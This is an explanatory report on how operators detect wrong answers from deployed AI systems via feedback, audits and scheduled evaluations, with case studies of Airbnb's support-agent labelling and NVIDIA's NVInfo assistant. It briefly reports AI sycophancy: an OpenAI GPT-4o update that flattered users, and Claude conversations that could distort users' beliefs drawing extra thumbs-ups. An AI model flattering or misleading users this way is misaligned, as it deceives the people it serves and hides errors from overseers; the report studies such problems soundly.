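# Finding an AI system's wrong answers after deployment through feedback, audits and scheduled evaluations

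## How wrong answers come to light once a system is in use

Companies use AI systems to answer customers' questions, help staff find internal documents, write software and decide which posts to take down. Before launch, developers usually test such a system on an evaluation set, a collection of questions that each have an accepted answer or a grading rule. After launch, the system receives questions for which nobody has written an answer, and developers can't tell from the earlier test score which of its new answers are wrong. A wrong output is an answer or action that a competent reviewer with the relevant facts would reject.

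Operators learn about wrong outputs in three ways. Users complain about the system or correct it (feedback). Reviewers check a selection of its real past outputs (audits). Engineers run the same test set on the live system at fixed intervals to see whether the score has changed (scheduled evaluations).

### Why the errors stay hidden

People usually ask an assistant questions they can't answer themselves, so they are poorly placed to judge its answers. The operator is often no better placed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, gathered practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. One obstacle they recorded is that the correct answers needed for checking arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and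 ML Production* (2026), a literature review, points out that in medicine an AI system's recommendation may also change the outcome that would have been used to check it. If a system warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors intervene successfully, the warning looks like a mistake.

Fluency can also make wrong answers harder to notice, because a language model writes them in the same assured prose as right ones. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people grade answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the graders relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. The study is largely qualitative, so it is better evidence that this happens than of how often. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed 9,830 Claude conversations from one week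 in January 2026. In the 12% where Claude produced a document, code or other finished work, users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points). These gaps are small and are only correlations, and some users may have tested the code elsewhere.

### Feedback

Feedback is any reaction that people volunteer or show through their behavior, such as a thumbs-down, a correction, a complaint or a repeated question. It comes from customers and from support agents, the human customer-service workers who see, use or correct an AI's suggestions. A thumbs-down may follow an answer within seconds, though a complaint about a refund that never came could take weeks. Feedback also exposes problems that nobody thought to test for.

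Users give little explicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found only 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions (0.16%) from the logs of a large Chinese assistant. The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones, so operators who also track behaviour have far more signals to examine. These signals are ambiguous, however, because people repeat themselves for many reasons.

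The users who do respond are also unrepresentative. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, likewise describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and adds that users rarely explain what went wrong.

A good deal of negative feedback doesn't concern an error in the first place. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted negative reactions from real conversations and had a language model decide which of them should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9% passed. A typical reject is the user who asks for a pasta recipe and afterwards mentions that it should be vegan. (A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these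 verdicts.)

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a signal finds errors. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. Recall is the share of all wrong outputs that the signal flags. A signal can score high on one and very low on the other.

A hypothetical assistant gives 100,000 answers a week, of which 4,000 are wrong. Users give a thumbs-down to 5% of the wrong answers and 0.5% of the right ones, which makes 200 thumbs-downs on wrong answers and 480 on right ones. As a way of finding wrong answers, thumbs-downs therefore have a precision of 29% (200 of 680) and a recall of 5% (200 of 4,000). Right answers get most of the thumbs-downs because there are 24 times as many of them, even though each is ten times less likely to get one.

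Now let the error rate rise by half, from 4% to 6%, while people's habits stay the same.

| | 4% of answers wrong | 6% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs-downs on wrong answers | 200 | 300 |
| Thumbs-downs on right answers | 480 | 470 |
| All thumbs-downs | 680 | 770 |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Recall | 5% | 5% |

Suppose an assistant starts making 50% more errors, and its weekly count of thumbs-downs rises from 680 to 770, or 13%. The rise is small because most thumbs-downs are given to right answers. Even an assistant that was never wrong would get 500 a week. A change in users' behavior could also produce a similar rise. If they marked down 0.6% of right answers instead of 0.5%, the total would reach 776 with no extra errors. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often the system errs, though each thumbs-down may be worth reading.

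The 3,800 unreported errors may not resemble the 200 reported ones, which would make low recall a more serious problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received thumbs-ups at a rate above the baseline. These conversations don't all necessarily contain a wrong output, but when one does, a thumbs-up makes the operator less likely to find it.

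### Audits

In an audit, reviewers check real past outputs. The reviewers may be domain experts, ordinary staff or contractors, and they usually take days or weeks to produce findings. At OpenAI, product experts review samples of an internal sales assistant's answers every week and fix the gaps they find.

In a random audit, every output has a known chance of selection, whether or not anyone complained about it. The audit can therefore find errors that users overlooked or liked, and its results can be used to estimate the overall error rate. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, treat a random sample as the simplest place to start. Their longer guide, *AI Evals*, compares random sampling with more targeted methods. Reviewing only the answers with negative feedback misses errors that users did not report, and letting a model flag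 likely failures favours the kinds of failure that the model can already detect. The guide advises keeping some random picks in every batch.

Random audits often miss rare errors. Suppose ten of the invented assistant's weekly answers contain a dangerous mistake about medicines. A random audit of 500 answers would include one of the ten in roughly one week out of twenty. Reviewing more answers helps, but reviewers' time is expensive. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) lists strict labelling budgets and extremely low error rates among the difficulties of monitoring.

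Reviewers also miss wrong answers. Oliveira and colleagues observed graders who accepted polished wrong answers even though their task was to evaluate them. A reviewer who cannot open the customer's account will also tend to accept a plausible answer about it.

Automated judges, language models that grade another model's outputs, can save labour, but they have so far been lenient. Hong and colleagues had 26 models judge equal numbers of answers that users had reacted to well and badly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the good answers but only 61.5% of the bad ones, and DeepSeek V3 recognised 11.6% of the bad ones. Many of the bad answers were long-winded or tactless rather than false, so these figures probably overstate how much factual error a judge would miss.

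The experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues bears more directly on factual and logical errors. They planted mistakes in good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to repair each answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment and once without. Where only the repair with the comment removed the mistake, they asked an automated judge to choose between the two versions. The judge preferred the corrected version only 54.6% of the time when the stronger of two models had done the repairs, compared with 80.9% for the weaker model. Mistakes that a strong model cannot find unaided seem to be ones that an automated judge also tends to overlook. If so, feedback is worth collecting even where a judge reads every answer.

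### Scheduled evaluation runs

Engineers assemble the test set, and software runs it every hour, day or week. The result is ready soon after each run, so engineers don't have to wait for a customer to notice a problem. Because the questions stay the same, a fall in the score can't come from a change in what people ask, whereas a rise in complaints always could. The score can still fall by chance, since a model may pass a question one day and fail it the next.

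A run can only reveal errors on the kinds of question in the test set. If the invented assistant's new mistakes all concern a product launched last month, a test set from last year will give the same score as before. Anthropic warns that automated tests create false confidence when they don't match real usage. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* tells developers to run their tests on every change, watch the live application for new cases and keep adding to the set. However, *AI Evals* notes that scores from an altered set may no longer be comparable with older ones.

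An evaluation set usually includes a regression set made up of past failures. Anthropic recommends that a system pass nearly all of its regression tests, so that any drop signals that something broke. A perfect score on these tests means that the old failures have not come back, but the system could still have a 6% error rate on everything else.

### From a signal to a fix

Feedback, audits and evaluation runs all produce signals that need further investigation. Suppose a customer gives a thumbs-down after the invented assistant promises a refund within 30 days. A reviewer checks the company's policy, sees that the period is 14 days, and confirms the error. For most of the 680 thumbs-downs, the reviewer would find that the answer was right, and the process would end there.

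The team then looks for the cause. The assistant may have fetched last year's policy page, in which case the model responded reasonably to the text it was given. *AI Evals* advises reviewers to write down every problem they notice, including those that aren't the model's fault, and to leave the search for causes until the team has decided which problems matter most. Once the team understands the error, they make the question and its correct answer a new test item, preferably before the fix, so that engineers can see the system fail the item and later pass it. The engineers then replace the old page. The last step is a threshold review to decide whether the assistant should keep answering refund questions without a human.

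OpenAI (2025) describes much of this loop in its own customer support. Support agents flag strong and weak conversations, some of these become tests, and the tests run continuously on the live system. The account does not include the number of errors this process catches.

Errors are harder to confirm when a machine also produced the reference answers. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a scheme for medical imaging in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and software compares them with the imaging system's predictions. Staff inspect the disagreements and feed the validated outcomes back into the monitoring. The review cautions that the extracted diagnoses may also be wrong, so either model could be at fault when they disagree.

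### The action threshold and the alarm limit

The last decision in the loop is about the action threshold, the confidence score above which a system acts or answers without a human. Suppose the invented assistant scores each draft answer between 0 and 1. It sends answers that score above 0.8 directly to the customer and hands the rest to a support agent. The assistant applies the threshold to each answer individually, before the customer sees it.

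An alarm limit is the measured error rate, or the fall in a test score, at which someone must investigate. It applies to many answers together, after the system has given them. If the operator sets the limit at 5%, a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6% crosses it, but the operator can only detect this if somebody is auditing answers to measure the rate. Participants in workshops reported by Rao and colleagues asked for something very similar under the name "deviation thresholds", which would trigger reviews or corrective action once a baseline exists.

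Setting the limit takes judgment. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), an operator has to balance false alarms, delay in detection, the number of answers that people must label, and how finely the monitoring separates groups of patients. For the invented assistant, a limit of 4.1% would trigger investigations after many ordinary weeks, while a limit of 8% would not trigger one for the rise to 6%.

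Moving the action threshold is only sometimes the right response to crossing the alarm limit. If an outdated policy page caused the extra errors, the remedy is a new page. If most of the wrong answers have scores between 0.8 and 0.9, raising the threshold to 0.9 would send them to support agents, but it would also send a larger number of right answers, which customers would then have to wait for. If the wrong answers have scores of 0.97, a threshold of 0.9 would still let them all through.

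## Airbnb's support agents label the AI's suggestions as they work

Support agents are in a better position than customers to notice a wrong answer. They know the company's policies, they can open the customer's booking, and they see the AI's draft before anyone acts on it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe how Airbnb, the home-rental platform, tried to make use of this. In its pilot, 40 support agents labelled the AI's suggested replies while they served customers. (The "agent" of the title is the human worker.)

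The support agents answered US customers by message, where a reply may take hours, so they had time to fill in a form. Each agent labelled about 11 cases a day alongside normal work, and together they labelled more than 5,000. At that rate, 40 people would label that many in about 12 working days. Zhao and colleagues list the short duration as a limitation.

Three models produce each suggestion. The first searches about ten thousand documents, including policies, help pages and past cases, and returns 75 of them. The second ranks these and passes on the best eight. The third writes a reply from the eight. A wrong reply can come from a missing document, a poor ranking or a writing model that misused good material, and each problem needs a different fix.

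### The four labels

The support agent sees two candidate replies in random order, sometimes from two different models, and marks which is better and by how much. This preference label can't reveal an error that both replies share. If both promise a refund that policy doesn't allow, the support agent may still mark the more polite one as better.

The adoption label records whether the support agent used the reply and, in free text, why. It comes closer to a judgment of the reply itself, since a real customer is about to receive it. But support agents also reject correct replies for their tone or length, so engineers need the written reason to identify factual mistakes.

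For the other two labels, the support agent scores the relevance of the documents the AI used, then flags missing knowledge, meaning any policy or unwritten practice that the support agent relied on and the AI didn't have. Suppose a guest asks about a refund after a host cancels, and the AI drafts its reply from the page on cancellations by guests. The support agent would mark that page as irrelevant and attach the policy on cancellations by hosts. Unlike a thumbs-down from the guest, these labels would show an engineer that the search had failed and provide most of a new test item, namely the question and the document that the search should have found.

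### Checking and filtering the labels

People who label during a working shift make mistakes, so an automated judge looked for contradictions between the labels and what the support agents did next, and human experts checked a sample. A support agent might prefer one reply and send the other, or reject a reply for its formatting and then write a message with the same formatting. Some advised a customer using a policy they had just marked as irrelevant, or quoted a refund amount without recording where it came from.

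The agreement score is the share of labels without such a conflict, averaged over the human and automated checks. Zhao and colleagues compared it with the score for Airbnb's older offline process, in which staff used spreadsheets and a separate tool to label past logs and simulated conversations. Agreement rose from 0.635 to 0.832 for preference, from 0.721 to 0.775 for adoption and from 0.436 to 0.923 for relevance. Missing knowledge has no offline score because the old tool couldn't capture it properly.

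Agreement shows only that a label matches what the support agent did, not that the reply was right. If a support agent believes a wrong reply, sends it and marks it as adopted, the label still passes the check.

After the check, rules removed labels with poor review scores and pairs with a weak preference, and an automated judge removed examples whose replies didn't follow their instructions. The judge removed 14.3% of the examples meant for the two search models and 34.5% of those meant for the writing model. Engineers then retrained all three models on a mix of new and old examples. Compared with training on new data alone, the mix raised search precision by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones. The engineers put the retrained models back into service and repeated the cycle. An update now took weeks, down from three months under the offline process.

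### What improved

Zhao and colleagues trained on the first 90% of the data by date and tested on the last 10%.

| Measure | Before retraining | Retrained on offline labels | Retrained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision@8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Citation correctness | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

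Recall and precision here refer to documents rather than errors. Recall@75 is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the 75 the search returns. Precision@8 is the share of the final eight documents that are relevant. The number of relevant documents in the final eight rose, on average, from a little under three to a little over three.

Citation correctness is the number of documents that both the model and a human cite, divided by the number that either cites. If the model cites A and B and the human cites A, C and D, the score is 0.25. Scores near 0.1 mean that the two lists of citations had little in common even after retraining.

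Helpfulness is an automated estimate of how likely support agents are to favour a reply. It combines a small model trained on human preferences with several GPT-4 judgments, and each part agrees with experts about 80% of the time.

Response correctness is the measure closest to a count of wrong outputs, because support agents review whether each reply is accurate and follows policy. Replies that failed this review fell from 149 to 118 per thousand. Retraining on the offline labels had already cut them to 132, so the live labels account for 14 of the 31 avoided failures. The faster update cycle may matter more than those 14, because if an update takes three months, replies based on a policy that changed in March can mislead customers until June.

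People who compared replies from the old and retrained systems preferred the retrained system's replies in 60% of cases and the old system's in 33%. The rate at which support agents adopted the AI's suggestions also rose by 4.5%, though Zhao and colleagues don't give the rate itself.

Another experiment shows why it helps to collect more than one label. When engineers trained the writing model only on clear preferences, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation correctness fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred replies that support agents had also adopted, helpfulness fell to 0.718, still above where it started, and citation correctness rose to 0.137. This is probably because people comparing two texts reward the one that reads better, but have a reason to check the source when they are about to send one.

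### When to ask for a label

Live chat leaves no time for a form, so Zhao and colleagues also tested whether support agents could label after the conversation. Across about 2,000 cases, the delay made almost no difference to agreement on preference, adoption or relevance. But agreement on missing knowledge was 76.5% for immediate labels and 63.9% for delayed ones, probably because support agents have to remember which documents they consulted, while the material for the other three labels is still on the screen. Zhao and colleagues recommend collecting the missing-knowledge label immediately where the channel allows a short wait, and the other labels later.

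The human checkers measured that gain at 6.5 percentage points and the automated judge at 18.5. Zhao and colleagues justify averaging the two by citing a correlation above 0.90, but this figure appears to come from only the eight pairs of averages in this experiment (four labels, each made immediately or later). Two checkers can produce similar averages and still disagree about many individual cases. Immediate labels still do better on the human figure alone, but the gain is about half the headline number.

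Labelling also takes time. The median times for the four labels add up to 5.75 minutes a case, or roughly an hour a day at 11 cases. The mean times add up to almost 16 minutes a case, or nearly three hours a day, perhaps because some forms stayed open while people did other things. Zhao and colleagues report that the labellers remained about as productive as agents who didn't label, but warn of fatigue over longer periods.

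### How far to trust the gains

The test cases came from the same support agents and the same form as the training cases. If the agents shared a misreading of some policy, the retrained models would learn it and the test would score the resulting wrong answers as correct. The models trained on offline labels were also at a disadvantage, because the test cases came from the new process.

The test was also small, at 500 cases (a tenth of 5,000). If each case supplied one reply, the live labels' lead over the offline labels in response correctness (0.882 against 0.868) comes to seven replies. Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error, and a lead that small could easily be chance, though the live labels came out ahead on all five measures.

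The automated filter may account for some of the improvement. Without it, the models trained on live labels scored 0.670 for recall, 0.394 for precision and 0.112 for citations, exactly the same as the models trained on offline labels. If these scores are correct, unfiltered live labels were no better than offline labels for search and citation, but three exact matches might also be a copying error. Zhao and colleagues report no run in which they applied the same filter to the offline labels, which would have shown how much the filter contributed.

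The improvement in preference labels is also doubtful. In the timing experiment, which used the same form, agreement on preference was about 67%, close to the old process's 63.5% and far below the 83.2% in the main comparison. Agreement on relevance stayed above 90% in both, so that result looks much more reliable.

Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* describes later work at Airbnb to test a production language model, without naming the product. The same automated judge's score drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while real improvements were typically 1–3%. Drift of about 1% could account for a good part of the live labels' 2.2-point lead in helpfulness over the offline labels. Saberidokht's team now stores each verdict and reuses it whenever the same output recurs, which removes the drift but also repeats any mistaken verdict.

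The same team has shortened the time between confirming a mistake and fixing it. Engineers train a small patch on examples of one bug in less than an hour on a single processor. They can release it the same day if it breaks nothing in areas that experts have reviewed. They also run regression tests from past incidents on every new version.

Companies that start from a stronger model will probably see smaller gains than the pilot did. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training on other models, helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion.

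### When support agents accept a wrong reply

The pilot relies on support agents to recognise wrong replies, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how often agents missed them. A tired agent may send a plausible but wrong draft with one click, and the draft then enters the training data as a good example.

The largest recent study of such choices, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), analysed a four-week experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in early 2024. About half of the 5,940 support agents received an AI assistant, which suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution for each chat. The support agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

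Support agents used the suggestions in 22.8% of chats when the AI's category for the problem matched the one they recorded at the end, and in 19.1% when it didn't. Ni and colleagues see this as a sign that agents used the tool selectively. The gap is too small to help much in finding errors. An operator who treated every unused suggestion as a possible mistake would catch 81% of the mismatches but also flag 77% of the matches. A mismatch is only a rough proxy for a wrong output, since the researchers inferred the AI's category from keywords and counted some vague suggestions as mismatches.

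Support agents sent an unedited suggestion in 17.1% of chats and an edited one in 4.4%. Unedited use grew steadily over the four weeks, while edited use stayed about level. The agents may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have stopped checking its suggestions.

The adoption rate also depends on who is working. Support agents whose customer ratings were in the lowest fifth before the experiment used suggestions in 39.3% of chats, compared with 18.3% for those in the highest fifth. A change in the staff rota could therefore shift the rate considerably even if the AI stayed the same. Workload may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. In a later survey, 66.9% of respondents said they tended to follow the assistant at busy times, but in the logs, support agents used it less when they had more chats open at once.

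Three other studies examined what people do when the AI is wrong, though none involved customer support. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online crowd workers made decisions about tutoring while shown an AI's label. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%, so expertise helped only a little. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on the same kind of question.

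*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, the kind that an action threshold would pass to a human. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right. On the questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and they adopted the model's answer more than half the time.

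The results in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) are more encouraging. Reviewers used AI recommendations to check whether each requirement was met for a default judgment, which a court can issue when a defendant doesn't respond. They relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the recommendations helped overall. Checking one requirement at a time may be easier than judging a whole reply, and a support agent's task could resemble either.

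A worked example shows how much this matters for an adoption label. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, which is close to the pilot's rate before retraining, and that support agents adopt 70% of the right ones. The adoption rates are invented, but the rate in the second column is close to the rate at which the tutors went wrong.

| | Support agents adopt 40% of wrong drafts | Support agents adopt two-thirds of wrong drafts |
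|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected | 90 | 50 |
| Right drafts rejected | 255 | 255 |
| Precision of a rejection as an error signal | 26% | 16% |
| Recall of a rejection as an error signal | 60% | 33% |
| Share of adopted drafts that are wrong | 9% | 14% |

In both columns, trained workers' rejections catch a larger share of errors than the 5% caught by thumbs-downs in the earlier example of an invented assistant, so they are still worth collecting. But in the second column, a training set of only adopted drafts has almost the same error rate as one that includes every draft (14% against 15%).

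Airbnb's form may give some protection, because an agent who has to compare two drafts and score the documents behind them probably reads more closely than one who can send a suggestion with a click. If so, collecting most of the labels after the reply, as Zhao and colleagues recommend for faster channels, would weaken that protection, and the agreement score wouldn't detect the change. A better test would be to have a second person with access to the booking and the policies review a random sample of adopted replies.

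Repeat contacts are another possible check, because they don't depend on the support agent's judgment. At Alibaba, access to the assistant raised customers' ratings slightly but had no measurable effect on how many returned with the same problem within three days. But customers came back after 38% of all chats, so a single return is weak evidence that the reply was wrong.

### Replies that no support agent sees

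In the pilot, every draft went through a human before reaching the customer, but Airbnb now resolves many cases without one. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company's AI customer service tool had resolved 45% of user inquiries without human intervention. Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026), a Dow Jones item from November, cites analysts who put the share at about 40% of all support issues in the latest quarter, up from 33% the quarter before. The two figures probably count different things. Nobody labels these replies before they go out, and a "resolved" case may include a customer who believed a wrong answer or gave up.

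Labels from human-handled cases are a poor substitute for labels on automated ones, since the human-handled cases are likely to be harder or more unusual. An operator has to find errors in the automated cases in other ways, such as through complaints, random audits and tests before release. Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, puts much of its effort into testing before release. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, 2026) describes how the bank measures its automated judges' agreement with other raters and compares scores in simulated conversations with results from live service. Across five deployments, Gupta found a strong correlation between the simulated scores and the live results. The live results include customer satisfaction and the share of customers who needed no human help, and either can be high even when answers are wrong.

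A high adoption rate isn't enough reason to lower the action threshold, because it can come from accurate drafts or from support agents who have stopped reading them. If support agents adopt nearly every draft about check-in times, for example, an operator might be tempted to let the AI answer those questions alone. The operator would first need to know how many of the adopted replies were wrong, and the support agents who adopted them can't provide that number.

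## NVIDIA's staff assistant and its 495 thumbs-downs

Most companies can't ask trained support agents to label an AI's suggestions all day, so they have to rely on ratings that ordinary users choose to give. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA collected such ratings and used them to build a test set. NVInfo, the company's internal assistant, answers employees' questions about benefits, IT problems, company policies, financial results and the cafeteria menu. In three months it received 1,224 ratings, 729 thumbs-ups and 495 thumbs-downs.

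### Who rated the answers

NVInfo received about 2,000 different queries a week from about 800 people, or about 26,000 queries over 13 weeks. Employees therefore rated roughly 4.7% of the answers and gave a thumbs-down to 1.9%. The true shares are lower if many people asked identical questions, because the weekly figure includes each question only once.

Even 4.7% may be the result of a special effort to collect feedback. In a talk about the same project, *Effective AI Agents Need Data Flywheels, Not The Next Biggest LLM*, Arunagiri (2025) says the team circulated a form asking employees to submit a few queries and report whether the answers were useful. Shukla and colleagues, however, describe the 1,224 ratings as coming from normal use. If many of them came from the form, the 4.7% mostly measures how often people give feedback when asked. The questions could also be unusual, since people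 may ask different things when they don't need the answer.

Unprompted ratings are usually rarer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and about 2% of conversations contained a rating.

Forty percent of NVInfo's ratings were negative, but the error rate across all answers may be lower, because Shukla and colleagues think dissatisfied employees are more likely to respond. They also write of feedback from 495 employees, but 495 is the number of thumbs-downs, and one person could have given several.

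### What voluntary reports leave out

A small pilot with students shows how much a satisfaction rating can miss. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave 26 college students a browser extension for reporting on their ChatGPT conversations. For each conversation they reported, students described its purpose and outcome, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and attached a link. Two researchers then read 194 conversations alongside the students' notes and counted a failure only if the notes or the rating indicated that the student hadn't achieved the goal.

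The average rating was 4.19, but 45 of the conversations (23.1%) had failed. Only about 12 conversations received a 1 or a 2, so an operator who investigated only low ratings would have found at most about 12 of the 45 failures. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 and said the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time.

The most common of these failures, with 15 cases, was ChatGPT answering a different question from the one the student had asked. The researchers found only seven factual errors, and students rated these higher on average (3.57) than the misread questions (2.80). Ojewale and colleagues suspect that students noticed some of the errors only in part, and they treat seven as a minimum. The count leaves out any false answer that a student believed completely.

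The students also chose which conversations to report. Ojewale and colleagues encouraged them to submit at least one a day, which would have produced 364 reports in two weeks, but received 206. They also asked students to leave out anything private. The 23.1% therefore describes only the conversations students chose to report, and the rate across all their use could be higher or lower. The researchers suggest also recording a random sample of conversations automatically to compare the two rates.

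### Repeated questions and changes of tone

NVInfo also records repeated questions and abandoned sessions, but Shukla and colleagues don't report how many there were or how often they pointed to an error. The student pilot gives some idea of how well such signals might work. Conversations with a follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. An operator who flagged every conversation with a follow-up would catch about 36 of the 45 failures, a recall of 80%. But the operator would also flag about 84 successful conversations, and reviewers would have to read more than 60% of all conversations.

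Tone is a narrower signal, which Nam and colleagues measured by having a language model judge the mood of developers' follow-up messages. The model found a negative tone in about 7% of turns and a positive one in about 1%, together 13 times as many turns as the ratings covered. Its label matched the researchers' own in 85% of negative cases. At first it often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so the researchers added a step that separated them from the developer's own words.

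A third of the developers' conversations contained only one prompt, so there was no later message to analyse. In the logs, a user who believes a wrong answer and leaves looks the same as one who leaves with a right answer. Developers with a more negative tone in the first four weeks were also slightly less likely to return in the next four (a correlation of 0.15), so later feedback may miss some of the unhappiest users.

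Researchers disagree about how useful such reactions are for improving a model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls them a noisy learning signal, citing a user who praises an answer and asks for the rest of it in the same message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the comments help. In real conversations, the stronger of their two models resolved 89% of complaints when it could see the user's comment and 70% when it couldn't, while the weaker model resolved 53% and 26%. An automated judge decided which complaints were resolved, but on these conversations it agreed with human annotators only a little better than chance would predict, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

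### Where an answer can go wrong

*Feedback by Design* (2026) describes thumbs and short replies as skewed towards coarse accept-or-reject judgments. NVInfo lets employees add a reason, but most only click a thumb, so engineers have to find the faulty part of the system themselves. As at Airbnb, each question passes through several stages, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong.

| Stage | Task | Possible failure |
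|---|---|---|
| Routing | Choose one of seven specialised components, called "experts" | Wrong expert |
| Rephrasing | Turn the question into search queries | Misread acronym or invented detail |
| Retrieval | Search the company's documents | Relevant document not found |
| Re-ranking | Put the most relevant documents first | Right document too far down for the model to see |
| Answer generation | Write a reply from the documents | Invented or missing facts |
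| Citation | Link to the sources | Wrong link or none |

One employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has. The router sent the question to the Holiday Expert, which holds holiday calendars for each region, when it should have gone to the Policies Expert. NVInfo replied that it didn't have enough information. Another employee asked about the role of the "RESS planning team". RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services, but the rephrasing stage changed the team's name to "Resource Planning team", and the search found no answer.

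These failures were easy to notice because NVInfo gave no answer. In a third, more worrying example, an employee in the Netherlands asked when payday was, and the rephrasing stage produced a search for American pay dates. That search could return a wrong date that a new employee would believe.

To find the cause, engineers need a record of every stage. *AI Evals* advises reviewers of long records to focus on the first failure, since early mistakes cause later ones. For each answer, NVInfo logs the chosen expert, the rephrased question and the documents found. Every four hours, software links these records to the ratings. But company policy forbids storing complete question-answer pairs, and Shukla and colleagues report that this limited their analysis.

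### What caused the 495 thumbs-downs

Shukla and colleagues attribute 26 of the thumbs-downs (5.25%) to routing and about 16 (3.2%) to rephrasing. They list the remaining 453 (91.5%) as "other errors".

The team extrapolated the rephrasing figure from 250 thumbs-downs that it reviewed by hand. The reviewers found ten wrong rephrasings, which is 4% rather than 3.2% and would scale up to about 20 of the 495. Scaling up is doubtful because the reviewers concentrated on questions for the component that searches the company intranet, and the remaining thumbs-downs may have had different causes. The paper's count of routing errors also varies, from 26 to 32. Even with the higher counts, routing and rephrasing errors together account for only about a tenth of the thumbs-downs.

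The team therefore repaired two stages but published no explanation for the other nine-tenths of the thumbs-downs. Shukla and colleagues call routing and rephrasing the dominant sources of failure, but they counted only those two. Their conclusion that retrieval, ranking and answer generation also need more work fits the numbers better.

Some of the 453 may be complaints about correct answers or about the system's reply time of about 12 seconds. Others will remain unexplained even after careful review. In the student pilot, the researchers had full transcripts and written notes but couldn't identify a cause for 11 of the 45 failures. Still, someone who read a random hundred of the 453 would probably learn which stage to repair first.

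### An automated judge with 108 false alarms

To find routing errors, the team gave an automated judge each question and the router's choice of expert, along with instructions that included 17 worked examples. The judge flagged 140 of the 495 thumbs-downs as wrongly routed, and human specialists confirmed 32 of these, a precision of 23%.

Shukla and colleagues nevertheless say the judge accurately detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but they don't show how they calculated this figure. It could be the share of the judge's flags that were false (108 of 140, or 77%). It could also be the share of correct routings that the judge didn't flag, which is 355 of 463, or 77%, if the judge missed no errors. Neither number measures recall, the share of routing errors that the judge found. For recall to be 77%, there would have to be about 42 routing errors among the 495 cases, and the paper doesn't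 describe a search for errors among the 355 that the judge didn't flag.

The judge still cut the number of cases the specialists had to check from 495 to 140. But if the team had trained a new router on the judge's verdicts without the specialists' check, the router would have learned to avoid 108 correct choices.

### From 32 corrections to a test set

The team added the 32 corrected routings to 729 "original" examples, which made 761. Removing duplicates left 685. The team used 60% of them (411) to train smaller routers and kept 40% (274) for testing.

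There were also 729 thumbs-ups, though Shukla and colleagues don't say that these are the same 729 items. If they are, the accepted answer for most items is whichever expert the old router chose before an employee clicked thumbs-up. Employees may like an answer for reasons other than its accuracy, as users did with an OpenAI update to GPT-4o that flattered them.

The old router would also agree with those labels by definition, so it would miss only the 32 corrections and score 95.8% (729 of 761). Its reported accuracy is 96%. The match could be a coincidence, since Arunagiri presents the 96% before describing how the team collected the ratings. If it isn't, the test can't detect any routing error that employees failed to notice.

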